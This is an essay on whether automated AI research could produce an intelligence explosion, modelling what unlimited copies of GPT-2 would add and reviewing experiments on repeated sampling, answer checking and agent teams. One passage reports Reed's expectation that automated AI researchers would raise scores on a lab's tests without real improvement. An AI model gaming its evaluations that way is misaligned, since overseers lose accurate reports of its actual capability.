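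A well-known argument against the intelligence explosion is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which many people would find absurd.

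Ord's point weakens the evidence from chess and Go, since the trend is linear partly because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites believers in an explosion to name a measure that has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning would qualify. But Thorstad also asks them to explain why an increase on their chosen scale should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI, and switching from Elo to odds doesn't provide that explanation.

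Chalmers tried to connect general intelligence to design ability by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability led to a large difference in what they could design, with Turing able to design a computer and the average person nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design a computer. The comparison therefore shows that design ability matters, but not that it rises with general intelligence.

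Some measures can also go to infinity without anything very dramatic happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once every 10 tasks on average. At 99% it fails once every 100, and at 99.9% once every 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100%, the time between failures approaches infinity, even though the system is only going from a few mistakes on those tasks to none. Ord compares this to early descriptions of black holes, in which an infinity at the edge turned out to come from the coordinates physicists were using.

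METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a similar measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. A system with an infinite time horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

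Taking a logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Whether growth meets the definition used by Cunningham and colleagues therefore doesn't depend on whether performance is measured in Elo or odds, though it does depend on whether it is measured by time between failures or by accuracy, since accuracy can't go above 100%.

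### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also get much smarter at AI research without getting much smarter at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI better at improving algorithms. This loop can continue even if the AI gets no better at running a business.

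Their condition for acceleration in algorithms is that two effects of a 1% improvement in efficiency add up to more than 1%. The first is its direct effect on the pace of further improvements, which is usually less than 1% because ideas get harder to find. The second is its effect through narrow capabilities. If the first is 0.5% and the second is 0.7%, the total is 1.2%, so the growth rate rises as efficiency rises.

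For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, efficiency gains must keep improving them. Suppose that every 1% rise in efficiency weakens this effect by 0.3%. The relevant total is then 0.9%, so the growth of broad capabilities slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster. These numbers are invented, but the paper suggests that the effect might weaken because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while other kinds of work may require data that labs don't have.

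The paper acknowledges that the division is too clean. It predicts that, in practice, a narrow acceleration would cover most tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, and that this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. A narrow acceleration could also become broad, for example if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns new skills from very little data.

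Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the stronger claim that automated AI research inside a data centre won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed expects the automated researchers to raise scores on the lab's tests without a matching improvement in the real world.

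The argument begins with the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers leave behind their code, so a model can learn from examples of their work. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Reed compares learning from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't solve the problem, because for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.

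Reed also doesn't think that a lab could simulate the missing experience, because its AI researchers would have no way to check whether a simulated negotiation or election resembled a real one. Some of the information doesn't exist until people respond to an actual product or decision. Reed concludes that AI has to work in the wider economy to acquire these skills, and that this will be slow and expensive.

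Reed's best evidence comes from programming, where automatic checks should work unusually well. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A lab could easily misjudge AI's work on diplomacy by even more.

The argument is weaker on whether AI researchers could invent a much better way of learning on the job. A system with that ability could leave the lab with little experience and pick up what it needed. Reed replies that the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method was best. But human researchers have found general methods using narrow tests. For example, a team at Google designed the transformer mainly for translation, but it became the architecture behind today's language models and also worked well on images and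 proteins.

Reed's argument also applies most clearly to a lab cut off from the world, but AI companies already sell their models to many customers. If a company could learn from the work its models do for customers, extra copies would help, because a million copies doing different jobs would gather experience much faster than one. Extra copies would help less where feedback is slow. For example, finding out whether a drug is safe after five years takes five years, however many copies a company runs.

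### Does it matter what we call it?

Someone who expects a labour explosion could accept all these distinctions and reply that it would still transform the world. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, used a definition that suits this view. It covers any AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It explicitly allows for either a single system or a collection of them, so a huge workforce of human-level AI researchers would qualify.

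Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year, which would bring many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion. Safety researchers and governments would have much less time to respond to each new system. The gap between competitors would also grow, since a company six months behind the leader would trail by what is now five years of progress.

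Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to strain labour markets, laws and democratic procedures that adjust slowly. These effects could occur even if no single AI were smarter than a person, but the acceleration would have to reach capabilities that matter outside the lab. A purely narrow acceleration would have smaller effects.

As with Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, a large workforce of human-level AIs could build something smarter. Human researchers got from GPT-2 to today's models, and equally skilled AI researchers should be able to continue that work. A labour explosion might then turn into the kind of explosion Good described, unless one of the limits above prevented it.

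This reply is persuasive for AI that can do everything a human researcher can, but not for large numbers of a weaker model.

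## What would unlimited copies of GPT-2 add to AI research?

Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would probably add very little to AI research, although the standard research equation predicts an unlimited speed-up. Suppose a lab with 1,000 human researchers can run as many copies of GPT-2 as it likes for free. Eth and Davidson apply the equation to AI that can already do every research task, so GPT-2 is far from the kind of AI they had in mind. But the case is still a useful test of the models, because most people would be confident of the answer before calculating anything. All the figures for GPT-2's abilities in this section are invented.

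### Counting the copies

The standard equation adds up researchers, so a modeller has to decide what fraction of a human researcher each copy is worth. Suppose it is one millionth. A trillion copies are then worth a million researchers, and together with the 1,000 humans they give the lab 1,001 times its original labour. If the duplication exponent λ is 0.6, research goes about 63 times as fast (1,001^0.6 ≈ 63), and the lab would make a century of progress at its original pace in about 19 months.

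Even if each copy is worth only a billionth of a researcher, the lab can get the same speed-up by running a thousand times as many copies, since copies are free. As long as each copy is worth more than zero, enough copies can produce any speed-up.

It is also unclear how anyone would arrive at the figure. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that future chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, partly by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. This is a reasonable way to count AI systems that already do research as well as people, but it would count any copy of GPT-2 that produces 100 tokens a minute as a full researcher. Producing a lot of words doesn't show that a system can do research. Preschoolers can do it too, and the same chapter compares the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the jump from a preschooler to a smart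 high-school student.

Tadepalli's example of Alec Radford and the first-year students has the same structure, with people instead of programs. If a student is worth a thousandth of Radford, the equation implies that 1,000 students match him and 1,001 do slightly better.

The duplication exponent doesn't prevent a thousand students from matching Radford, even though they would surely repeat a lot of each other's work, because the equation applies the exponent to total labour. Radford counts as 1,000 units of labour, and so do the students together, so both totals shrink by the same amount, as if Radford duplicated work even when working alone. A modeller could fix this by applying the exponent only to the number of people. With an exponent of 0.6, it would then take 100,000 students to match Radford instead of 1,000, but some number of students would still be enough.

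The implausible assumption is that the students' contributions add up to the same kind of work that Radford produces. A thousand students can label data, run experiments that someone else designed and fix many bugs, but none of this amounts to deciding to train a large model on next-word prediction and see what it learns. If none of the students would think of that idea or recognise it as promising, a larger group of similar students wouldn't either.

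Students are more likely than copies of GPT-2 to advance AI research. They learn from their work, and they vary in talent, so a large enough group probably includes a few who could become excellent researchers. Copies of GPT-2 all have the same fixed parameters, so although random sampling makes their outputs differ, no copy is more talented than the others or improves with practice.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first, because everyone can use an idea once it exists. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and then combine the results. In the GPT-2 lab, humans would have to do most of this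 coordination. A copy can take in only about 750 words at a time, so it couldn't read many of the other copies' reports, let alone decide which were worth following up.

The way labs hire is some evidence against the view that only the number of copies matters. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that if a shortage of junior-level coding were holding up progress, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind would hire more junior coders. The argument has limits, since new employees take up managers' time and copies might cost much less. Still, well-funded labs have not tried to replace their best researchers with enormous numbers of beginners.

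### Tasks that GPT-2 can't do

If AI can do only a share α of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula caps research capacity, however many copies the lab runs, at

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the capacity of the human staff alone. The elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, so the tasks are complements: doing much more of one makes up only partly for doing too little of another.

The reason for this cap is easiest to see when AI can do half the tasks. At first, the staff spread their time evenly over all the tasks. When unlimited copies take over half of them, the staff move to the other half, which then gets twice as much human effort. If σ is zero, so that no task can make up for another, research capacity doubles and can go no higher. In general, moving the staff to the remaining tasks multiplies capacity by 1/(1 − α).

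*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* reaches the same figures informally. Having AI that matches humans on 50% of research tasks is loosely like doubling the number of researchers, and at 90% it is like having ten times as many. At 100%, the lab is limited by the chips it has to run virtual researchers, rather than by people.

If σ is above zero, a second effect raises the cap. The lab can do far more of the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the limited amount of work its staff can do on the rest. For example, a lab with unlimited programming might build many versions of an experiment and so depend a little less on choosing the right one in advance. If σ is 0.61 and AI can do half the tasks, this effect multiplies capacity by a further 2.96. Total capacity is then 2 × 2.96, or about 5.9 times that of the staff alone.

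The second effect stays finite because research capacity depends on the sum of a penalty for each task, and no penalty can fall below zero. A task's penalty shrinks as the lab puts more effort into it and reaches zero with unlimited AI effort, so unlimited effort on the automated tasks removes only their share of the total. The penalty for each human task is the effort on it raised to the power −(1−σ)/σ, or about −0.64, so doubling the effort cuts the penalty to 0.64 of its old value. Since only half the tasks still have a penalty, the total falls to 0.32 of its old value. Capacity is the total penalty raised to the power −σ/(1−σ), or about −1.56, so it again rises by a factor of about 5.9.

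The cap for other values of α and σ, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, is:

| Share of research tasks AI can do (α) | Cap if σ = 0 | Cap if σ = 0.61 | Cap if σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 760,000 |

The middle value of σ comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, and Tadepalli treats 0 to 0.83 as the plausible range. Similar models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values are based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which may be a poor guide to how easily extra coding replaces good judgement in an AI lab. The uncertainty is enormous for an AI that can do 90% of the tasks, but it hardly matters for one that can do 1%, because the cap is then between 1.01 and 1.06 throughout the plausible range.

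Suppose, generously, that GPT-2 can do 1% of the tasks in AI research, and that a copy working on one of them is worth a millionth of a person. The first 10 million copies replace ten people, who move to other tasks, and the lab then has the capacity of about 1,010 researchers. Up to this point, Tadepalli's model agrees with the counting model. But any number of further copies adds the equivalent of at most 16 more researchers. If λ is 0.6, unlimited copies of GPT-2 make the lab's research about 1.6% faster, whereas a trillion copies made it 63 times faster in the counting model.

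Even a share of 1% may be too high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the best language models of 2019 "barely coherent". A lab might use GPT-2 to sort web pages by how closely they resemble ordinary prose, or to fill out a test dataset, but few other uses come to mind. If the true share is zero, the copies add nothing and the cap equals the capacity of the human staff.

Many of the tasks GPT-2 can't do are also unlike programming. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that AI research also involves deciding which experiments to run, spotting important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures. A lab can't easily make up for a lack of these by doing more routine work, which suggests that σ is low for these tasks.

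The cap exists only if σ is below 1. At 1 or above, enough copies working on 1% of the tasks could make up for any shortage in the other 99%, and the speed-up would again be unlimited. The disagreement with the counting model is therefore about whether research tasks are complements. Experience of research suggests that they are. A lab with excellent code but no ideas worth testing produces little, as does a lab with good ideas but bad code.

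Tadepalli's model still counts copies within each task. It treats an AI that does a task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli acknowledges that the original objection therefore still applies, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. If a task as broad as "propose a new architecture" counted as one GPT-2 can do, because it can write a paragraph that looks like a proposal, a trillion bad proposals could substitute for a good one. To give a sensible answer, the model must count a task as one AI can do only when the AI's work is good enough to use.

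### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the discoveries in a field to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents can reach only those below a certain height. An agent here is an AI system that works through a project on its own. If φ is the share of apples that agents can reach, then

apples remaining = φ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − φ) e^(−r_H x_H)

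Here x_H is spending on people, x_A is spending on agents, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each group finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick.

Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans". Suppose the tree has 1,000 apples and agents can reach 100 of them. One run of an agent finds 95% of the apples within its reach, so it picks 95. A second run finds 95% of the remaining five, or about 4.75. All later runs together can add only a quarter of an apple. A human team that finds 9.5% of the tree's remaining apples each year also picks 95 in its first year, so one run of the agent looks as good as a year of the team's work. But the team picks another 86 in its second year, for a total of 181, compared with just under 100 from two runs of the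 agent.

This is a different problem from researchers getting in each other's way. The second run could be perfectly coordinated with the first and still find almost nothing, because the first run has already found nearly everything this kind of agent can find. The standard equation can't represent this because it uses a single number for the state of technology, so it makes no difference whether past progress came from easy discoveries or hard ones.

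Suppose φ is 1% for GPT-2. Unlimited copies then pick ten apples and stop. Without them, the human team would have reached the same total about five weeks later. The humans then continue to pick 9.5% of whatever remains each year, as they would have anyway, so the lab's head start stays at about five weeks.

Unlimited copies of GPT-2 bring a tiny benefit in both models. In Tadepalli's model, the 1.6% speed-up saves the lab nearly six days every year, because each new project includes the same kinds of task and the copies can do their share again. In the apple-picking model, each discovery can be made only once. Real research has some of both, since labs always need more code and more data, but an optimisation that halves the cost of training is available only once.

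If copies cost money, the lab might not run any. Cunningham and Shetty find that the lab should start with agents only if φ times r_A is greater than r_H. When φ is 1%, an agent has to pick the apples within its reach more than 100 times as fast per dollar as people do. If an agent meets this condition, the lab should spend on it first, until its return falls to the human level, and then spend the rest of the budget on people.

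Research on GPT-2 itself provides some evidence for the model. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a modern agent look for ways to train a small GPT-2 model faster. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes. About 20 of them helped, and together these cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not ground-breaking. They included adjusted constants and even changes of random seed.

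In a public competition to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Human contributors developed a new optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the parameters, which cut training time by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with contributions from AI systems that saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the optimiser dates from 2024, when the competition was new and large gains were easier to find. They also rely on loose estimates of how much progress agents of March 2026 could make before running out of improvements within their reach, giving about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. Their model predicts that stronger agents will find improvements that these agents can't, so the estimates should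 soon be out of date.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider a second version of the model, in which agents' discoveries can help build better agents that reach higher apples. Each generation's reach depends on how many apples people and agents have picked so far. Below a certain number, nobody can build a useful agent. Above it, the process sustains itself without human help only if apples are dense enough just above the agents' current reach that each gain in reach leads to a larger gain in the next generation. The number of copies doesn't appear in this condition, because the model already assumes that agents pick everything they can. If GPT-2's ten apples aren't enough to build a better agent, more copies of GPT-2 won't pick any others.

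### The infinite-monkeys objection

Both of these models give GPT-2 a fixed limit, but one could argue that it has none. GPT-2 chooses each token at random and gives every possible token at least a tiny chance, so it could produce any text short enough to write down. According to the infinite monkey theorem, a monkey that hits keys at random forever will almost surely type the works of Shakespeare. By the same reasoning, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would write every paper that a great AI researcher could write.

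Infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would write every possible paper, and a perfect way to recognise the right one would let us find it. But a program that picks letters at random would also write every paper, and so would a person tossing coins and translating the results into text. The argument doesn't depend on GPT-2's abilities, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 can do AI research.

GPT-2 is much better than chance at writing plausible text, so the practical question is how many tries it would need to complete a research task. Suppose the task takes 100 steps, a copy has a 50% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then 0.5^100, so a success takes about 10^30 tries on average. If each step were a single token and the lab could generate 10 trillion tokens a day, roughly the capacity that Chan and colleagues attribute to OpenAI, that many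 tries would still take more than two million times the age of the universe.

A small improvement in reliability helps far more than a huge number of copies. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, the task takes about 38,000 tries. At 99%, it takes about three. A lab could easily run 38,000 copies, and almost any computer could run three, but no lab will ever be able to run 10^30.

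The calculation assumes that every step carries the same independent risk. Tadepalli cites a similar model by Ord, in which an AI has a constant chance of failing per unit of time the task would take a human, so its success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer. A system can do better than this if it notices and repairs its own mistakes, but GPT-2, which sometimes changed the subject for no reason, probably couldn't do that.

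The task becomes easy even for GPT-2 if a supervisor says after every step whether it was right, and the lab discards the wrong steps before going on. Each step then takes two tries on average, so the whole task takes about 200 tries instead of 10^30. But the supervisor has to know, at each of the 100 steps, whether the research is heading in the right direction. Someone who can do that hardly needs GPT-2, because if each step were a choice between two options, flipping a coin would help them just as much.

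Even a check at the end of the task has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution and one in a million wrong ones. Among 10^30 attempts, about one would be correct, and someone would have to find it among the roughly 10^24 wrong solutions that also passed. More copies don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A better test or a model that is right more often would help.

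Testing ideas also takes compute. In Karpathy's experiment, each proposed change needed a training run of about five minutes on one chip. At that rate, 700 changes take 58 hours, roughly the length of the whole experiment, so adding more agents without more chips would have achieved little. The experiment worked because about one idea in 35 was good. If only one in 10^30 were good, finding it would take about 10^25 years on one chip. A lab with unlimited inference compute to run GPT-2 but an ordinary amount of experimental compute could not test enough of the ideas to find the good ones.

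In many fields, checks are even slower. The summary of the interview with Ord gives the example of an AI that learns to run a café by trial and error and would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. Ord also notes that some experience takes calendar time, and that no number of copies can get experience from events that haven't happened yet. In AI research, one slow check is whether a method that works in small models still works in a very large one.

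Unlimited copies could also be wired together. Computers are built from logic gates, which are very simple parts that can do almost nothing by themselves. If GPT-2 could act as a reliable logic gate, with enough copies voting to cancel out mistakes, then a large enough network of copies could in principle run any program, including one much smarter than GPT-2. But someone would have to design the network, and that design would be the smarter program, with the copies serving only as a far more expensive replacement for ordinary chips.

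The objection is strongest where there is already an exact check that is easy to run. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, a lab can run 10,000 copies and keep any proof that passes. People still have to choose a theorem worth proving and state it correctly, but within those limits extra copies extend what the lab can achieve with a weak model. They can also raise α, the share of tasks AI can do, which Tadepalli's model treats as independent of the number of copies. How much they raise it depends on how often real models succeed by luck and how often people can recognize those successes.

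## What happens in experiments when a weak model is run many times?

A weak model run many times solves far more problems than it does in one try if each try has a real chance of success and there is a reliable way to pick out the correct answers. Otherwise, extra tries add little. Most of the experiments use models much stronger than GPT-2, but a few include models of roughly its size.

### Coverage

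Researchers usually measure the effect of extra tries by coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 500 tries, that chance rises to over 99%. If the chance on each try is zero, it stays zero for any number of tries.

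An average score can hide this difference. Suppose two models each succeed on 1% of their tries at a set of 100 problems. One has a 1% chance on every problem, so 100 tries at each will solve about 63 of them. The other always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, so it will still have solved only one after a million tries. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that as the number of tries grows, coverage approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance. In principle a language model has some chance of producing any text, which is the basis of the infinite-monkeys objection, but a chance of one in 10^30 is effectively zero.

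Most sets of problems lie between these extremes, and the model tends to solve the easy ones first. If it has a 1% chance of solving a single problem on each try, every 69 extra tries halve the chance that the problem remains unsolved. For a mixed set, halving the share of unsolved problems often requires multiplying the number of tries by a fixed factor. If that factor is four, going from 40% unsolved to 5% takes 64 times as many tries. The same paper shows that coverage also grows more slowly when tries are correlated, for instance because a model keeps making the same mistake.

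### Maths answers and contest programs

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent tries at each problem. Every try used the same prompt, so the answers differed only because models pick their words with some randomness. The problems came from two sets of maths word problems, one set each of formal proofs and programming contest problems, and the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. Each try at a bug is a long series of steps, and the limit there was 250 tries.

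| Model | Problems | Solved in one try | Solved in many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) |
| Pythia-160M | Maths word problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) |
| All eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 tries) |

The result for software bugs beat the best single-try system of the time, which solved 43%. All these models are now far behind the frontier, but the Pythia results are still the most useful for thinking about GPT-2 because the two are close in size. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion. Pythia-160M is about a tenth of GPT-2's size.

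Pythia-160M solved 57% of the problems when given 10,000 tries at each. If its chance of success on a single try had been the average, 0.27%, on every problem, it would have solved essentially all of them. It missed 43%, so its chances must have varied widely between problems, and on many they were probably well below one in 10,000.

Some of the successes may also have been lucky guesses. On MATH, a try counted as correct if its final answer was right, regardless of its reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorted 7,399 MATH training problems by the form of their answers and found that about 56% had answers that a random guess could plausibly match, such as small whole numbers or simple fractions. A program that picked random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would almost certainly produce any given one within 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions with correct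 answers and found over 90% of them sound, but those came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model, on easier problems.

A model can't guess a contest program this way, because the program has to give the right output on a whole set of hidden tests. Brown and colleagues suggest a different reason for the zeros: Pythia was trained on less code than the other models. The two explanations could both be true, and neither gives reason to expect GPT-2 to do better. Even the largest Pythia model, which has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2, didn't solve a single contest problem.

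*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) later used coverage to study what training adds to a model, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and could solve some problems that the trained models couldn't. On this account, the training mostly made good answers more frequent, so the original model could match the trained one if it had many tries and a perfect checker. This kind of improvement would then be equivalent to a definite number of copies of the original model. But the result dates from April 2025, and longer or different training might well produce reasoning that the original model would never have found.

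### Choosing among the answers

High coverage is useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer. A proof checker does this automatically for formal proofs, but a lab that doesn't already know the answer to a maths word problem needs another way to choose among its 10,000 candidates.

Brown and colleagues tested three ways to choose among a model's answers: taking the most common one, taking the one a scoring model rated highest, and combining the two. With 100 tries per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems, and with 10,000 tries it did so for 98.44%. Over the same range, the share of problems for which the chosen answer was correct rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with the selection method that improved most. The extra 9,900 tries helped little without a better way to choose. If the right answer turns up only five times in 10,000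 tries, voting will pick a more common wrong answer.

The same gap appears in a different task with newer models. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models that look at a screenshot and give the coordinates of where to click. With eight tries and perfect selection, accuracy would have risen by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points. Choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points. When the extra tries produced a correct location, it often appeared only once or twice among the eight.

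A lab could use more AI judges to do the checking, but adding judges has the same problem as adding tries. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Sixteen judges from five model families gave only as much evidence as about 4.7 independent ones. Even a unanimous verdict from a panel of ten was equivalent to only about 3.5 independent votes.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

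Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run it on a few examples. These tests are quick to run but incomplete, so a wrong program can pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) that such false positives limit what a weak model can achieve, even with infinitely many tries.

Suppose a model writes a correct program on 1% of its tries, and on another 1% it writes a wrong program that passes the tests. If the lab runs the model until a program passes, that program will be wrong half the time. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first try is therefore more reliable than any number of copies of the weak one.

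Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of simple programming tasks, each available in an ordinary version and a version with many more tests. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per task for one set and 50 for the other, then ran the programs that passed the ordinary tests on the longer list. Weaker models had more false positives, meaning programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the longer list. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no number of tries would have let them match it. One false positive was a program that was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

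Extra tries can increase the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of producing a correct program on half of a lab's tasks, which are easy, and a 0.1% chance on the other half, which are hard. On every task, each try also has a 1% chance of producing a false positive, a wrong program that passes. After one try per task, only about 4% of the passing programs are wrong, since nearly all of them come from the easy tasks. If the lab keeps trying until every task has a passing program, 46% are wrong, because most passing programs for the hard tasks are false positives.

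Whether the lab should stop early depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues assigned different penalties to false positives and treated computing as free. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With smaller penalties, the best number varied a lot between models and was much higher for some. Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know the true penalty, which would be high for security software and low for a throwaway script.

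These results apply when a lab can't improve its tests. Better tests raise the limit, and a proof checker removes it. But writing a better test often takes the same understanding as writing the program, and a weak model lacks that understanding.

### More training or more tries

Labs spend computing on both training and tries, so researchers have also asked which is the better use of a fixed amount. The answer depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the 70-billion-parameter version, using equal computing to run each. The smaller model always had higher coverage on both sets of maths word problems and on formal proofs, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contest problems.

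Running a weaker model several times can solve more problems for less money than running a stronger model once, at least when a test suite selects the correct solution. Five tries per bug with DeepSeek's model solved 29.62% of the software bugs for $10.80 in total. One try with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39, and one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. However, DeepSeek's model was only modestly weaker than the other two, and a much weaker model such as GPT-2 would be unlikely to match them no matter how much was spent on extra tries.

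Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied the trade-off between model size and number of tries. They used 106 versions of small models, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, all smaller than the full GPT-2. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and k tries take about 2Nk operations per token of output. A smaller model can therefore be trained on more text and make more tries with the same total compute.

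On the same budget, a model with 37 million parameters could train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 tries, while a model with 901 million could train on about 4.7 billion tokens and make one try. On a set of simple arithmetic reasoning problems, the small model's coverage was 57.9% and the large one's was 18.4%. The best small model beat the best conventionally trained one on all eight tasks, though on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, their scores were only 0.14% and 0.07%.

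The experiment shows that model size is a poor measure of how strong a model is. It doesn't show that many copies beat a more intelligent model, because the small models were trained with as much compute as the large ones, and the extra text they were trained on made each copy better. Coverage also counts a problem as solved if just one of 27 answers is right, and it leaves out the work of finding that answer.

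Roberts and colleagues fitted two formulas to their results, and the formulas disagree about unlimited copies. One of them predicts the average of −log(coverage), a kind of error score, as

error = E + a/N^x + b/D^y + g/k^z

where the other letters are constants. More tries shrink only the last term. With infinitely many, the error is still E + a/N^x + b/D^y, so only a bigger model or more training can reduce it further. The other formula assumes that the model's chances on different problems follow a smooth distribution in which no problem has a chance of exactly zero. In that case, enough tries eventually solve everything. Both formulas gave reasonable predictions for models with much more training than the ones used for fitting, with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4%. But a few dozen tries can't distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a billion, so the better fit of the first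 formula doesn't settle what happens in the limit.

Anthropic compared upgrading the model with using more tokens in its research agents, which search the web for hard-to-find information. The number of tokens the agents used explained 80% of the variation in their performance, which suggests that running more agents helps a great deal. But upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. On that task, one copy of Sonnet 4 was therefore equivalent to more than two copies of Sonnet 3.7, though the result doesn't establish how many more.

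### Teams of agents

Every try so far has been independent, but copies could also divide up the work and talk to each other, as human researchers do. AI companies already sell such systems. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 could split a task among up to 100 sub-agents and its successor K2.6 among up to 300, while Anthropic warns in its coding agent's documentation that returns diminish beyond a handful of teammates.

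Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is the largest controlled comparison of teams and single agents among these studies. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, with up to four agents, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. The agents in a team either worked under a coordinator, debated one another, did both, or worked separately and pooled their results.

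Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, agents working separately lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

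Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicted success across all the combinations. More capable models did better, but the number of agents by itself had no effect they could distinguish from zero. Using a team tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. Weak models might therefore benefit more from teams, since they have more room to improve, although the weakest model in the study was still far stronger than GPT-2.

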